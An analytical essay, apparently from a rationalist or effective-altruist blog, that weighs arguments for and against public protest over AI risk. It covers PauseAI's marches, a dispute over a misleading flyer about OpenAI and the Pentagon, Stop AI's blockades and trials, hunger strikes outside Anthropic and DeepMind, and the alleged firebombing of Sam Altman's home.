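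Another commenter on the same post noted that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good. It fails if people have very different values, or if incentives they don't notice affect their decisions. The commenter thought the curse more relevant to effective altruism than to most groups, because similar ideas of the common good had attracted its members. This is a good reason for EAs to take one another's objections seriously, but people who share goals can also overlook the same problems.

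### What the votes measured

Percy's score of −30 is a poor substitute for the vote in the model. Established users' votes count for more, so the score could have come from a few of them or from many newer users. One reader wished that posts had a separate disagreement vote, so that readers could strongly reject the plan without discouraging a well-meaning newcomer.

The replies also gave different reasons for opposing the picket. People who expected Percy to stand alone on the pavement thought the protest would waste a week, so they put its value close to zero. Only those who expected real damage were objecting to the kind of act that the unilateralist's curse makes dangerous. A low score doesn't show which reason someone had, and people in the first group might not have opposed a better-organised protest.

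Later scores fit that possibility. The EA Forum's *PauseAI* page shows a score of 129 for a post by Elmore and two others about PauseAI's international protest, and 141 for *Why I'm doing PauseAI*. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* stood at −13. The comparison is loose because these posts appeared on a different forum and at different times. Still, EA Forum users evidently don't vote down every proposal to protest. They may have voted down the barricade post because the barricade broke the law, because they distrusted the organisers, or because the post's argument was weak.

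People sometimes vote to limit what others see. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* thought attention would encourage others to harm themselves, so they strongly downvoted the post and reported it to the moderators. That may have been responsible, but it makes the score a worse measure of how many people thought the strike would help.

Scores can still be useful. A LessWrong commenter discussing dangerous information argued that voting reduces the unilateralist's curse because most decisions are small and frequent, so people can learn from the scores on one another's posts. The commenter added that if only experts can see a danger, they have to explain it before voting will work. Percy's critics did explain their objections, and he could learn much more from those explanations than from the score.

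### When deference prevents useful protests

Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents have often brought about progress by doing what most of their contemporaries opposed. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought he should not leak them, so a vote among that group would have stopped him, though a vote that included the public might not have. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successful dissidents and forget the others.

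*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the concession further. It argues that people already have strong reasons to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion. It also claims that acting alone does more good than harm in most areas, and that a general rule against it would hold back progress. The post recommends that people who want to stop someone argue about specific harms instead of relying on a vague warning. Many of Percy's critics did argue about specific harms, so mentioning the curse added little to their case.

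Bostrom and colleagues agree that a norm of conformity would make things worse in a group that is already too reluctant to act alone. Some evidence suggests that AI safety was such a group. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore writes that pursuing PauseAI forced her to quit her job and eventually to give up a community she loved. In the 2022 thread on persuading researchers to stop, one person described a vague inhibition about even considering such campaigns, though others had discussed them for years without feeling any. After the thread's main post proved popular, one reader wondered whether the consensus against such campaigns had ever been real. If people misjudge what their peers believe, a rule to act only when the majority would approve can stop a protest that the majority would have supported.

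Deference also needs a time limit. Bostrom and colleagues describe how American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, agreed on guidelines and lifted the moratorium. Nobody offered Percy a similar meeting or a date for a decision. A newcomer whose peers tell him only to wait and consult more people may wait indefinitely.

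Deferring to peers avoids the unilateralist's curse only if everyone does it. PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, so by deferring, Percy could have delayed the start of protests against AI companies by only a few weeks. An organised group can at least restrain the people who join it. In a statement after an attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI (2026) argued that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Scott Alexander reported in *Open Thread 428* that on the March 2026 march, other marchers shushed someone who tried to start a chant of "You will not replace us!", a slogan associated with white nationalists.

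A group can't hold people to its rules after they leave. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) quotes Elmore as saying of Stop AI's founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, "I kicked them out." Expelling them protected PauseAI's rules, but the two men were still free to blockade OpenAI under another name.

The day after Elmore's February 2024 protest at OpenAI, Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, asked the EA community to design mechanisms against harmful decisions by individuals, and wanted "stronger norms around unilateral actions". He had attended the protest and thought protests in general could be great, but he believed its publicity had misled people about OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. Elmore answered that PauseAI US was not an EA organisation, didn't need or want EA's approval and would not submit to its mechanisms.

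A group that campaigns among the general public has no obvious duty to let one movement's members overrule it, so Elmore was right to refuse them a veto. But she could have benefited from more criticism beforehand. After a commenter named Jason explained how someone new to AI safety would read her announcement, she thanked him and admitted that she had probably been out of touch with such readers, and that her proofreaders, who were also immersed in the issue, hadn't warned her. Consulting critics takes time, and Elmore estimated that she had spent about eight hours over several months answering Samin's questions about her protests, though he disputed parts of her account. But a few readers from outside her circle, with no power to cancel the protest, could have caught the problem in much less time.

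## Whether protest makes the cause look cranky or dishonest

Elmore's proofreaders had not considered how her announcement would read to someone who had never heard of her cause. Some critics thought a protest would put such people off however well she worded the announcement. Others worried more that the protesters might come to believe their own slogans. These worries need different evidence, because whether the public likes a protest or takes it for a crowd of cranks doesn't show whether the protesters reason carefully and check their facts.

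### How a crowd looks to strangers

Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, wanted advocates to reach the general public through newspapers, podcasts and comedians, because he thought that AI researchers, officials in Washington and people who argue about AI online had mostly made up their minds. PauseAI was already trying to reach the public, but he thought it was acting too early and could do a great deal of harm. He feared that most people would first hear about the idea of extinction from AI through "those crazy fringe protestors".

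He drew on a paper about changing public opinion, which he summarised as finding that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and on the first attempt. A failed attempt leaves them knowing more and harder to persuade. If a protest is that failed attempt, a better article or interview afterwards is less likely to persuade them.

He also had a simple model of how protests grow, in which some people will march without seeing a crowd first and others join only after seeing a large enough one. Suppose 30 people will march first, 50 more will join after seeing 30, and 200 more after seeing 80. The marches then grow from 30 to 80 to 280. But if the 50 have no opinion about AI yet, every later march will also have 30 people. Elmore's San Francisco protests, which steadily drew 25 to 40 people, fit this model.

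In the comments he argued that a small protest might be worse than none. Strangers are wary of an organised group that has gathered to oppose something, he said, especially if the cause is unfamiliar or sounds weird, because they can't predict what such people will do. A flyer can link to a full explanation, but someone who sees a sign from across the road can't tell whether the person holding it is thoughtful or has experts on their side. He expected AI labs to exploit this by encouraging newspapers to associate protesters with vandalism, or with the Unabomber, who killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against technology. By 2026 anyone linking protesters to violence could also have cited the attack on Sam Altman's home.

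Elmore called the fear that protests would backfire baseless. She thought rationalists tend to sort people into those for and against technology, and that Ruthenis was projecting this way of thinking onto the public. She said most people would never think that a group asking for a pause on AI opposed technology in general, let alone that it resembled the Unabomber. Another user objected that Ruthenis was describing what he thought other people believed, and Elmore answered that this was the projection she meant.

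Neither of them had data on how strangers react. Ruthenis argued that many people on LessWrong and in EA shared his concern, and that if plenty of people believe others make the association, this is almost the same as others making it. That doesn't follow if all of those people are guessing about a public they rarely talk to. His argument also has an internal problem. If a passer-by learns almost nothing from a sign, glimpsing one is hardly a failed attempt at persuasion that leaves people better informed and harder to move. He needs the bad impression to last without any argument attached, but the paper he summarised was about arguments.

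The public may also have a different prejudice from the one Ruthenis feared. A commenter on his post described people whose bosses had told them to use AI tools that didn't work and then blamed them for the results. These people were sick of AI, but anyone who told them it was improving quickly sounded like their deluded bosses. On this account, protesters risk sounding like AI salesmen. Most people would probably find Ruthenis's own hopes odder than carrying a placard. In a passage about how to win over technologists, he said he was fully in favour of immortality, bringing back the dead and "eating the galaxies".

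Some activists don't mind if their group looks extreme. One commenter recalled seeing protests by the climate group Extinction Rebellion and disliking the methods but agreeing that somebody needed to do more. The commenter thought people who react this way go on to join more moderate organisations with the same aim. That can happen only if they already have some sympathy for the cause, as the commenter did.

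### What people say on the street

The PauseAI volunteer who expected between a quarter and a half of people to be open to the idea of extinction risk told sceptics on LessWrong to put on a T-shirt, hand out flyers in a busy place and see for themselves. The volunteer predicted that nobody would want a flyer until they heard it was about AI, that the first people to get annoyed would be those who thought the person handing them out was promoting AI, and that most of the real arguments would come from people who thought social change was impossible. The volunteer said these predictions came from experience and from the reports of nearly everyone else who had tried it.

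Such reports are evidence against the more extreme fears, because regular volunteers would notice if strangers commonly took a person in a PauseAI shirt for a dangerous fanatic. They also support Elmore's view that hostility to technology is not a handicap with most of the public.

The fraction is much less reliable. It presumably describes people who talked to the volunteer, and those who find activists alarming will tend to keep walking. If one passer-by in ten stops, a quarter to a half of those who stop is only 2.5% to 5% of everyone who went past. People who stop may appear to agree out of politeness, and the volunteer decides who counts as open to the idea. The volunteer suggested bringing a clipboard to record the results, and another user replied that nobody should write on it while a person is talking, because this would change what the person said.

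Talking with one friendly volunteer is also different from walking past thirty people with megaphones. Ruthenis was worried about the crowd, so even an accurate count of good conversations wouldn't show whether that worry was justified. That would require surveying people who had walked past a protest and similar people who hadn't.

Some of PauseAI's image problem may be among effective altruists themselves. One writer on the EA Forum went to the group's 2026 conference, which included lobbying training and a protest, and was pleasantly surprised by how reasonable its strategy and messages were. The writer had apparently expected worse, even though effective altruists have far more chance than most people to find out what PauseAI says.

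### How journalists described the protests

Far more people read about a protest than see it, so the wording of news coverage matters more than how the protest looks in person. Elmore had thought that "don't share your model weights" was a simple message for the 2023 protest at Meta (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it). But in a dialogue that jacobjacob hosted three weeks after the protest, she described an astonishing amount of confusion. Some people disliked the activist tone, and others found the message too technical. Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly thinking foreign companies couldn't build models as good as Meta's. She had come to see dealing with the media as almost adversarial, because any nuance gave someone a phrase to misquote.

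The news coverage of 2026 was more favorable than this experience would suggest. Headlines generally gave the size of the crowd, the companies and the demand. Hindustan Times reported that protesters marched to demand AI regulation, Yeni Şafak that Londoners demanded a pause on advanced AI, and the AFP report in La Nación that demonstrators asked Trump and Xi for a treaty. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, put the October protesters' slogan, "Freeze AI Now", in its headline. A reader of any of these would know roughly what the marchers wanted, which is more than Ruthenis expected a bystander to learn from a sign.

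Reporters also mentioned people who were hard to dismiss as cranks. The San Francisco Chronicle quoted Aleesa Carbo, the AI safety fellow who marched in July, and in November KQED noted that a former Anthropic researcher was in the crowd. Such coverage would compete with the article about vandals that Ruthenis imagined.

The arrests of 19 November changed the emphasis of the coverage. KQED and Pho both led with them, although a much larger rally had come first. Editors have good reason to put an arrest in a headline, but a reader who saw only the headline would have learned that the police had to deal with protesters at Anthropic and little about why they were there.

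This coverage shows that the press can report fairly on a lawful march, but not what readers thought of the marchers, because mockery usually appears in columns and on social media rather than in news reports. Editors who found the protests silly could also have ignored them.

Organisers also post their own publicity online every day, with no reporter to tone it down. PauseAI eventually withdrew its endorsement of Elmore's group, PauseAI US. In its statement, PauseAI set out a rule against attacking people's character, because it considered such attacks contrary to its commitment to non-violence. Some LessWrong users sympathised, because they thought Elmore's personal criticism of people in the field had lost the movement allies. Others thought the rule absurd, because in their view campaigners have to be able to say that an executive can't be trusted. One person suggested a sensible compromise,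 in which an organisation states checkable facts, such as a promise a company made and later dropped, and leaves judgements of character to individuals.

### The clean room

In the 2023 dialogue, Rob Miles said he was glad somebody was protesting but recoiled from it himself, because activists usually struck him as people shouting something too simple to be true, as loudly as they could. His own sign at the Meta protest read "Careful Now" because he wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse.

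Miles compared careful reasoning to making computer chips. Workers in a chip factory wear masks, cover their hair and go through an airlock because a speck of dust can ruin the product. In his view, people working on a question that most people get wrong have to keep out wishful thinking and social pressure with the same care. He compared politics to mud wrestling. He thought it might be just as hard and valuable as careful reasoning, but he didn't see how anyone could do both at once.

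Miles described how campaigning can change what campaigners themselves believe. A campaigner words a claim in a certain way because it persuades people, then forgets the reason and believes the distorted version. Campaigners who sound more confident than they are also have an incentive to become that confident. They may come to identify with the claim, which makes it painful to notice a mistake. Miles said he sometimes caught himself doing this, even though his videos only explain things and he isn't trying to beat anyone. He saw three options: sticking to the truth, doing whatever works in politics, or switching between the two. He distrusted the last because he doubted that people can keep the two modes separate.

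Elmore thought people could switch between activism and truth-seeking. She thought rationalists talk as if someone who commits one small lapse can never sincerely seek the truth again. She also denied that she was sliding into activism because it was easy or fun. Some people had warned her that protesting might corrupt people because they enjoy it too much, and she replied that so far it hadn't been fun at all.

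Before she organised any protests, Elmore had been closer to Miles's position. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, June 2022), she proposed a firmer separation between discussion, which "should stay pure from politics", and interventions such as running for office. She wondered whether people involved in political campaigns should stay out of some of EA's internal debates. Stefan Schubert replied that political involvement might make EAs more concerned with reputation and put more arguments off limits. This separation would protect the rest of the community but not the campaigner's own judgement, which was Miles's concern.

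Elmore answered that campaigners can make a slogan less specific without making it false. "Pause AI", for example, leaves out how long the pause should last and who should enforce it. One reader of the dialogue agreed, borrowing the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words work differently in different kinds of exchange. People know not to read a placard as a policy paper.

A speaker can use the slogan "Pause AI" in good conscience only as far as they are happy with what people take it to mean. Miles said someone might read it as a demand to stop all AI, including narrow systems that could save lives and that he considered perfectly safe. Elmore said she did mean to pause both development and deployment, so she could use the slogan comfortably. Miles would have been uneasy using it, even though he leaned towards a pause by then. Protesters with identical signs can therefore disagree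 about the policy without knowing it.

Miles also worried about adding more arguments to the case, because opponents can answer the weakest one and appear to win. If a campaigner makes only one strong argument, opponents have to answer it or ignore it. He wanted separate groups for separate views, including a group of proud Luddites whom he could argue with. A coalition march instead puts people who fear extinction behind the same banner as people who object to data centres.

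By the end of the dialogue, Miles had moved some way towards Elmore's view. He had come to suspect that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was a failure by their own standards, though he wasn't fully convinced. A LessWrong moderator who chose to promote the dialogue thought that much of the distaste for advocacy was a bias, but that the community still needed to work out how to run campaigns without damaging its habits of thought. Examples of protesters making the mistakes Miles described would be better evidence that protesting harms people's reasoning than distaste, which is poor evidence.

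### Whether letters and op-eds are any better

The LessWrong user who called protesting a waste of researchers' time also called it a symmetric weapon, meaning one that works equally well for true and false claims. A crowd fits that description if people with a bad cause can gather one as easily as people with a good cause, whereas a proof doesn't, because true claims are much easier to prove than false ones. The user argued that protesters have to cut their message down to what fits on a poster and hide their disagreements to appear united. If they change anyone's mind, the user wrote, it is for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case.

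A little probability makes the objection more exact. An observer who sees a protest should revise their opinion like this:

*odds after = odds before × (chance of such a protest if the claim is true ÷ chance of such a protest if it is false)*

If a protest is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, an observer learns nothing about the claim from it. Suppose the marchers are AI researchers, who would be twice as likely to march if the danger were real. An observer who gave the danger a 10% chance should then raise it to about 18%. So the strength of the evidence depends on who is marching and what they know. A march by a few hundred members of the public shows that people are worried, which a politician may want to know, but it is very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

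The same formula applies to an open letter. A long list of ordinary signatories is no better than a large crowd at distinguishing a true cause from a false one, and signing is easier than marching. The 2023 pause letter was better evidence where its signatories were experts. So was the 2026 letter from lab employees, who knew the technology and had financial reasons to want it to succeed. But that advantage came from who signed rather than from the format, since a march of lab employees would be good evidence too.

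An op-ed has room for reasons, and a reader can check some of them, but most readers of an article about extinction will still rely on the reputation of the writer and the newspaper. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such risks, reported in a comment on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* that the group's research had found a leading AI professor in a trusted outlet to be the most effective messenger. The research also found that longer items had more effect, which is some comfort to people who want to persuade by argument. The finding about professors is less reassuring, because authority also lends weight to an eminent professor who is wrong.

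Op-eds are no safer from misrepresentation than protests. In 2023 Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers in the field, argued in a long, careful *Time* article that governments should be willing to enforce a ban on advanced AI, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation. Ruthenis complained about how heavily opponents had emphasized Yudkowsky's willingness to accept that risk. The article gave critics better material than any placard had.

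False causes can use protest as well as true ones can, so a chanting crowd is poor evidence for a claim. That symmetry is a weaker reason not to protest, unless the protesters' alternative is a proper technical debate that the public and its representatives would follow. Usually the alternative is a letter, an op-ed or a meeting, and false causes can use those too. Campaigners do control whether their message holds up under scrutiny, and Elmore's protest at OpenAI in February 2024 tested that.

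### The announcement about OpenAI and the Pentagon

Elmore had planned a general protest at OpenAI about a month and a half ahead, with a pause as the main demand. She then added a smaller demand in response to a news story. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), the old policy had prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new one still listed developing or using weapons as an example of forbidden harm, but dropped the general ban on military uses. OpenAI hadn't announced the deletion, and said it had rewritten the page to make it clearer.

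In her publicity, Elmore urged people to tell OpenAI to stop working with the Pentagon. She first claimed that the company had changed its charter, which sets out its mission and is a far more serious document than the usage policy it had actually changed. She corrected this before the protest and added a note admitting the error. In the corrected version, which Samin reproduced, she went directly from the deleted ban to a report in *Time* that OpenAI would take the Pentagon as a client, then concluded that a company whose boundaries "can be revised out of convenience" couldn't be trusted.

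Samin accepted that the charter error was an honest mistake, but he objected that the corrected version left out what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon. The known work was an open-source cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. The day after the protest, Samin spoke to three participants who were surprised to hear this. His housemate had learned the details before the protest and lost interest in going. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought OpenAI might be helping Israel through the Pentagon.

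Samin had also raised the problem in advance. On 31 January he told Elmore that people without the context would take "the Pentagon as a client" to mean help with offensive operations. In his message, as he later quoted it, he suggested saying that OpenAI reported working on cybersecurity, that nobody knew whether it was also working on weapons, and that its governance wouldn't stop it from doing so.

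The claims in the publicity were of very different quality:

| Claim | How it holds up |
|---|---|
| OpenAI changed its charter | False, and Elmore corrected it before the protest |
| OpenAI deleted a ban on military uses without announcing it | True |
| OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client | Broadly true, but misleading without the nature of the work |
| OpenAI had gone back on its ethical boundaries | Disputed, because a usage policy is mainly a set of rules for customers |

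Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, explained the last of these with an example from his own site. LessWrong's terms ask users not to send it too many automated requests, but the site exempts search engines and has never promised not to make exceptions. On this view, OpenAI had broken no commitment. Samin went further, claiming that the old policy wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from building weapons for the Pentagon under a separate agreement.

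That may be right as a matter of contract, but it makes the change sound less important than OpenAI did. A company spokesperson told Army Technology that it "was not clear" whether the old policy's ban would have allowed the DARPA work, and that the update was meant to provide clarity and "the ability to have these discussions". When The Intercept asked whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, OpenAI declined to say. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, thought the narrower restriction could open a lucrative market. Elmore was right that the policy had changed and that the change made military work easier, but her readers could still come away with a false idea of what the work was.

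The two main worries about protesters' reasoning both bear on what went wrong. Elmore wrote that after repeating the word "charter" she had "even kind of convinced myself" that OpenAI had crossed a much more serious line than it had. Miles had described a very similar process to her four months earlier, except that hers began with a slip of the tongue rather than a persuasive phrase. She didn't blame a partisan frame of mind for the rest. She said she had been busy with logistics, had panicked when she found the error, and had rushed to fix one word without rereading the whole text. She would gladly have sent out a better correction if somebody had given her one.

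The wording about the Pentagon also shows the limits of her defence of slogans. "The Pentagon as a client" was unspecific and true, as she had said a good slogan could be. But most people who read it next to a sentence about warfare would think it meant weapons, which she didn't want them to believe. A campaigner can check for this by asking what a stranger will assume. Samin's check was that people should become more likely to join a protest as they learn more about the facts, whereas his housemate had become less likely to.

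Samin blamed the lack of checks within EA, and at first said he was accusing the community as a whole, not Elmore personally. He later came to think she knew the message was misleading, and changed the post's title to blame one person. Elmore denied any intent to deceive and found the accusation hurtful. Several readers urged him to write "misleading" instead of "deceptive", which implies intent. Jason also avoided implying intent in his comment, which scored 49, while Samin's post scored 19.

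Jason's reason for strictness was practical. Someone new to AI safety who discovered what the flyer left out would probably stop listening to the group and think slightly better of OpenAI. He argued that people who decide both sides are spinning the facts tend to do nothing, which helps whichever side already has more power. AI companies can also reach more people, so campaigners lose more than the companies do when both sides use spin.

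Elmore decided that her first employee would check all of PauseAI US's communications, and conceded that she should have removed the language about hypocrisy. But she stood by the demand, because she saw cybersecurity as a first step towards other military work. Habryka thought the message had been a mistake but sympathised, because he thought running a protest took a certain defiance that was hard to combine with rethinking its whole message at short notice. He had been to an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one, because its message seemed deceptive to him and he doubted that working with the military made extinction much more likely. Afterwards, he also worried that attending future PauseAI events would count as support for demands on OpenAI that had little to do with a pause.

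Another commenter, JWS, called the affair a storm in a teacup and doubted that it would matter as much as the quarrel about it. The protest was small, and there is no sign that the wording affected how the wider public saw the movement. But Elmore lost the support of people who already shared her fears and had time to check what she wrote, because of that wording.

Her fear that the cybersecurity work was only a first step was reasonable, since OpenAI's later contract with the Pentagon brought a new round of protesters to its office in March 2026. She could have expressed it on the flyer in 2024 without hiding anything, by writing that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses and that the cybersecurity work might lead to something worse.

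## Whether lawful protest leads to disruption or violence

Elmore's flyer misled some of its readers, but her protest was orderly and legal. A different objection applies even to an honest, orderly march. On this view, lawful protest leads some people to go further, either because it attracts people who already want to or because it convinces others that marching isn't enough. Their acts then turn the public against everyone who campaigns on AI risk. As a rough formula:

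*damage to moderates = (extra radical acts that lawful protest causes) × (damage each act does to moderates)*

Only extra acts count, so a person who would have blocked the door anyway adds nothing to the total. The damage per act could even be negative if people who dislike a blockade become more sympathetic to the group that only marches. Violence should be considered separately, because an attack that hurt someone would count heavily against a protest that caused it even if public opinion didn't change.

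These radical acts put different people at risk, though people often group them together. A blockade breaks the law and mostly delays the company's work. A hunger strike is usually legal and endangers the striker, while a firebomb can kill someone who never agreed to take part.

### Stop AI's blockades

Stop AI's October 2024 plan was for its members to sit in front of OpenAI's gate until the police arrested them, then return after each release until a judge kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that someone broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The organiser who posted the plan on the EA Forum hoped that winning would leave them free to keep blocking AI companies' doors.

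One forum reader told the organiser that the group would hurt its cause by claiming in its press release, in bold, highlighted type, that AGI had a greater than 99% chance of causing human extinction. The reader expected people to compare this with what experts believe and dismiss the group as cranks. Another reader doubted that people check such claims, since Extinction Rebellion had done well despite making claims about extinction that went beyond the science. The organiser broadly accepted the criticism of the release.

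On 22 February 2025, activists chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it, according to prosecutors cited in IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement nearby, but they refused to move. The group had said at least six people would risk arrest, and KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests for trespassing.

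Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Stuart Russell testified for her, but in June 2026 the jury rejected her necessity defence and found her guilty of four misdemeanours. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge had dismissed one of the four, interfering with a business, because of free-speech concerns (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*), but the district attorney's office still listed it among the convictions. Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, of which she would serve seven days, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

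The verdict doesn't bind other juries, but it left Stop AI without the legal freedom its plan depended on. For a while, the group, which was founded to break the law, was becoming more conventional. Kaufmyn said it had already begun moving its demonstrations from the companies to City Hall, because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies".

In November it resumed its blockades, this time at Anthropic. Pho reports that Reichstadter was one of four people arrested, and that a police lieutenant said each would get a ticket and a court date and be released. Even if all four had attended the earlier rally, they would have made up less than 4% of its crowd of more than 100.

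Lawful campaigners haven't always distanced themselves from people who break the law. David Krueger, a listed speaker at two of Trazzi's marches, said that Kaufmyn could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. Such praise makes it harder for marchers to ask the public to judge them separately from Stop AI.

### The expulsion of Sam Kirchner

Sam Kirchner's case fits the fear of escalation better than the blockades do. Elmore had already expelled him from PauseAI when Stop AI announced in November 2025 that it had expelled him too. Stop AI alleged that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It also said that he had made statements renouncing non-violence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. These accusations came from his former colleagues, not a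 court. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices at around the same time.

If the accusations were accurate, Kirchner went from a group that forbids breaking the law to one that breaks it peacefully, and then gave up on peaceful methods. But both groups expelled him, and Stop AI said it had warned the police about him. Its members could do so because they knew him. If he had never joined a group, nobody might have noticed that he had changed.

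### The hunger strikes of 2025

During his hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, Reichstadter consumed only water, vitamins and electrolytes. On the first day he left a letter with a security guard asking Dario Amodei for a meeting, and he told The SF Standard (*Hunger strikers in SF and London*) that he would continue until Amodei agreed. According to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Anthropic never responded, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. In London, Trazzi fainted and ended his strike within days on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet, who had started with him, continued.

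Reichstadter said that AI had created an emergency and that people should act as if it were real. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. He told Dazed that he had looked for a request that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks.

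An EA Forum reader thought a hunger strike might work either by coercing Anthropic or by attracting public attention. The reader ruled out coercion and thought public attention unlikely, because AI safety was not about to become a major public concern and Anthropic wasn't even the best-known company neglecting it. The reader expected the strike to impress mostly people in EA and rationalist circles who already agreed, and thought some of them might copy it.

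The reader was right about coercion. The strike did get attention outside those circles. Morgan lists coverage in Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge, though many of these outlets' readers already follow technology. Trazzi said he was striking in support of Reichstadter, and a 71-year-old activist who had joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic said she might begin her own strike.

Another EA Forum reader was unsure whether hunger strikes help, but thought effective altruists were far too quick to conclude that they don't. Seven people voted to agree with this comment and none to disagree, so the forum's readers were less hostile than its most critical comments suggest.

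### Samin's argument against risking one's life

On LessWrong, Mikhail Samin, who had criticised Elmore's publicity in 2024, praised the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started. He thought a hunger strike could be powerful if it had a just demand, supporters, a wise strategy, and a target who would either give in or look like a villain. He didn't think these strikes met those conditions. He thought passers-by needed to learn that scientists were also frightened of AI and why, but would learn only that someone was very frightened of it.

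Samin also wanted the community to assume, as a norm, that most people who decide to sacrifice their lives for the cause have misjudged the benefit, especially if others who share their values disagree with them. One reader replied that he was willing to die for even a fairly small reduction in the risk of human extinction, and called the maths trivial.

With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in eight billion would save one life on average, enough to offset one death. Almost any hopeful guess about a protest's effect will exceed that figure, even a badly wrong one, and the calculation ignores the chance that a death would damage the cause. It therefore doesn't guard against wishful thinking, which is a good reason to want Samin's norm. Another reader agreed with him for a more personal reason. He feared that suicidal people who needed help would persuade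 themselves that their deaths could reduce the risk.

Trazzi answered that most of Samin's criticism applied to Reichstadter's strike and not to his own. He was monitoring his health, medics were nearby, and he said that employees of several technology companies, including DeepMind, had supported him on the street. Someone who had spoken to him beforehand still thought the strike made no sense as a threat. This person argued that DeepMind could ignore Trazzi if he wasn't willing to die, and should still ignore him if he was, in which case he would also lose the chance to do something more useful. They understood that Trazzi mainly hoped other people would join in.

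Readers also disagreed about the demand. One called it very smart because DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, knowing that the other companies would refuse. Samin thought accepting it would achieve little for the same reason, and suggested asking the companies to call on governments to stop everyone. Four months later, Hassabis gave a favourable answer about a collective pause that was close to the statement Trazzi had sought with his hunger strike. No public evidence connects the two, but the timing suggests that the hunger strike is more likely to have influenced him than the marches, which hadn't begun.

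### The hunger strike of 2026

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic, so he had begun on 23 November, four days after the blockade. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* says he was protesting against recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He wanted Anthropic to stop it, put all its money into lobbying for a treaty between two countries, and warn its users directly about its product.

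Unlike Reichstadter, Callender gave Anthropic several ways to end the strike. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and would stop if the company met any of them. He expected Anthropic to get bad press if the strike lasted 40 days or more, and he planned to protest at OpenAI next. By the third day another protester had joined him.

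Callender had demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month before the strike, so he moved from an ordinary form of protest to a more dangerous one. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes meeting him in October at a picnic for people who work on AI or campaign about it. He said he now crossed the road while cars were still coming, because saving about ten seconds was worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit, though it wouldn't be if he had much more time left.

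At those odds, the trade breaks even for someone who expects to live another billion seconds, or about 32 years. An ordinary 22-year-old can expect to live longer than that, and so should wait for the cars to pass. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a decade has less to lose, and a hunger strike or a criminal record will also seem less serious to them. But this reasoning starts from a forecast about AI that people can pick up from a book or a podcast without ever going to a protest.

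### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, the authorities allege that he smashed the glass doors there with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. They also allege that he travelled to the city to kill Altman because of his views on the risks of AI.

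Prosecutors hadn't proved any of this by the summer. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to charges that included attempted murder. ABC Color's *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026) reports that his public defender said that he had been in a mental health crisis and that the charges were excessive. On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

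His connection to organised protest was slight. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), PauseAI said he had never had a role in the group. He had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that he posted as "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and wrote about existential risk on Substack.

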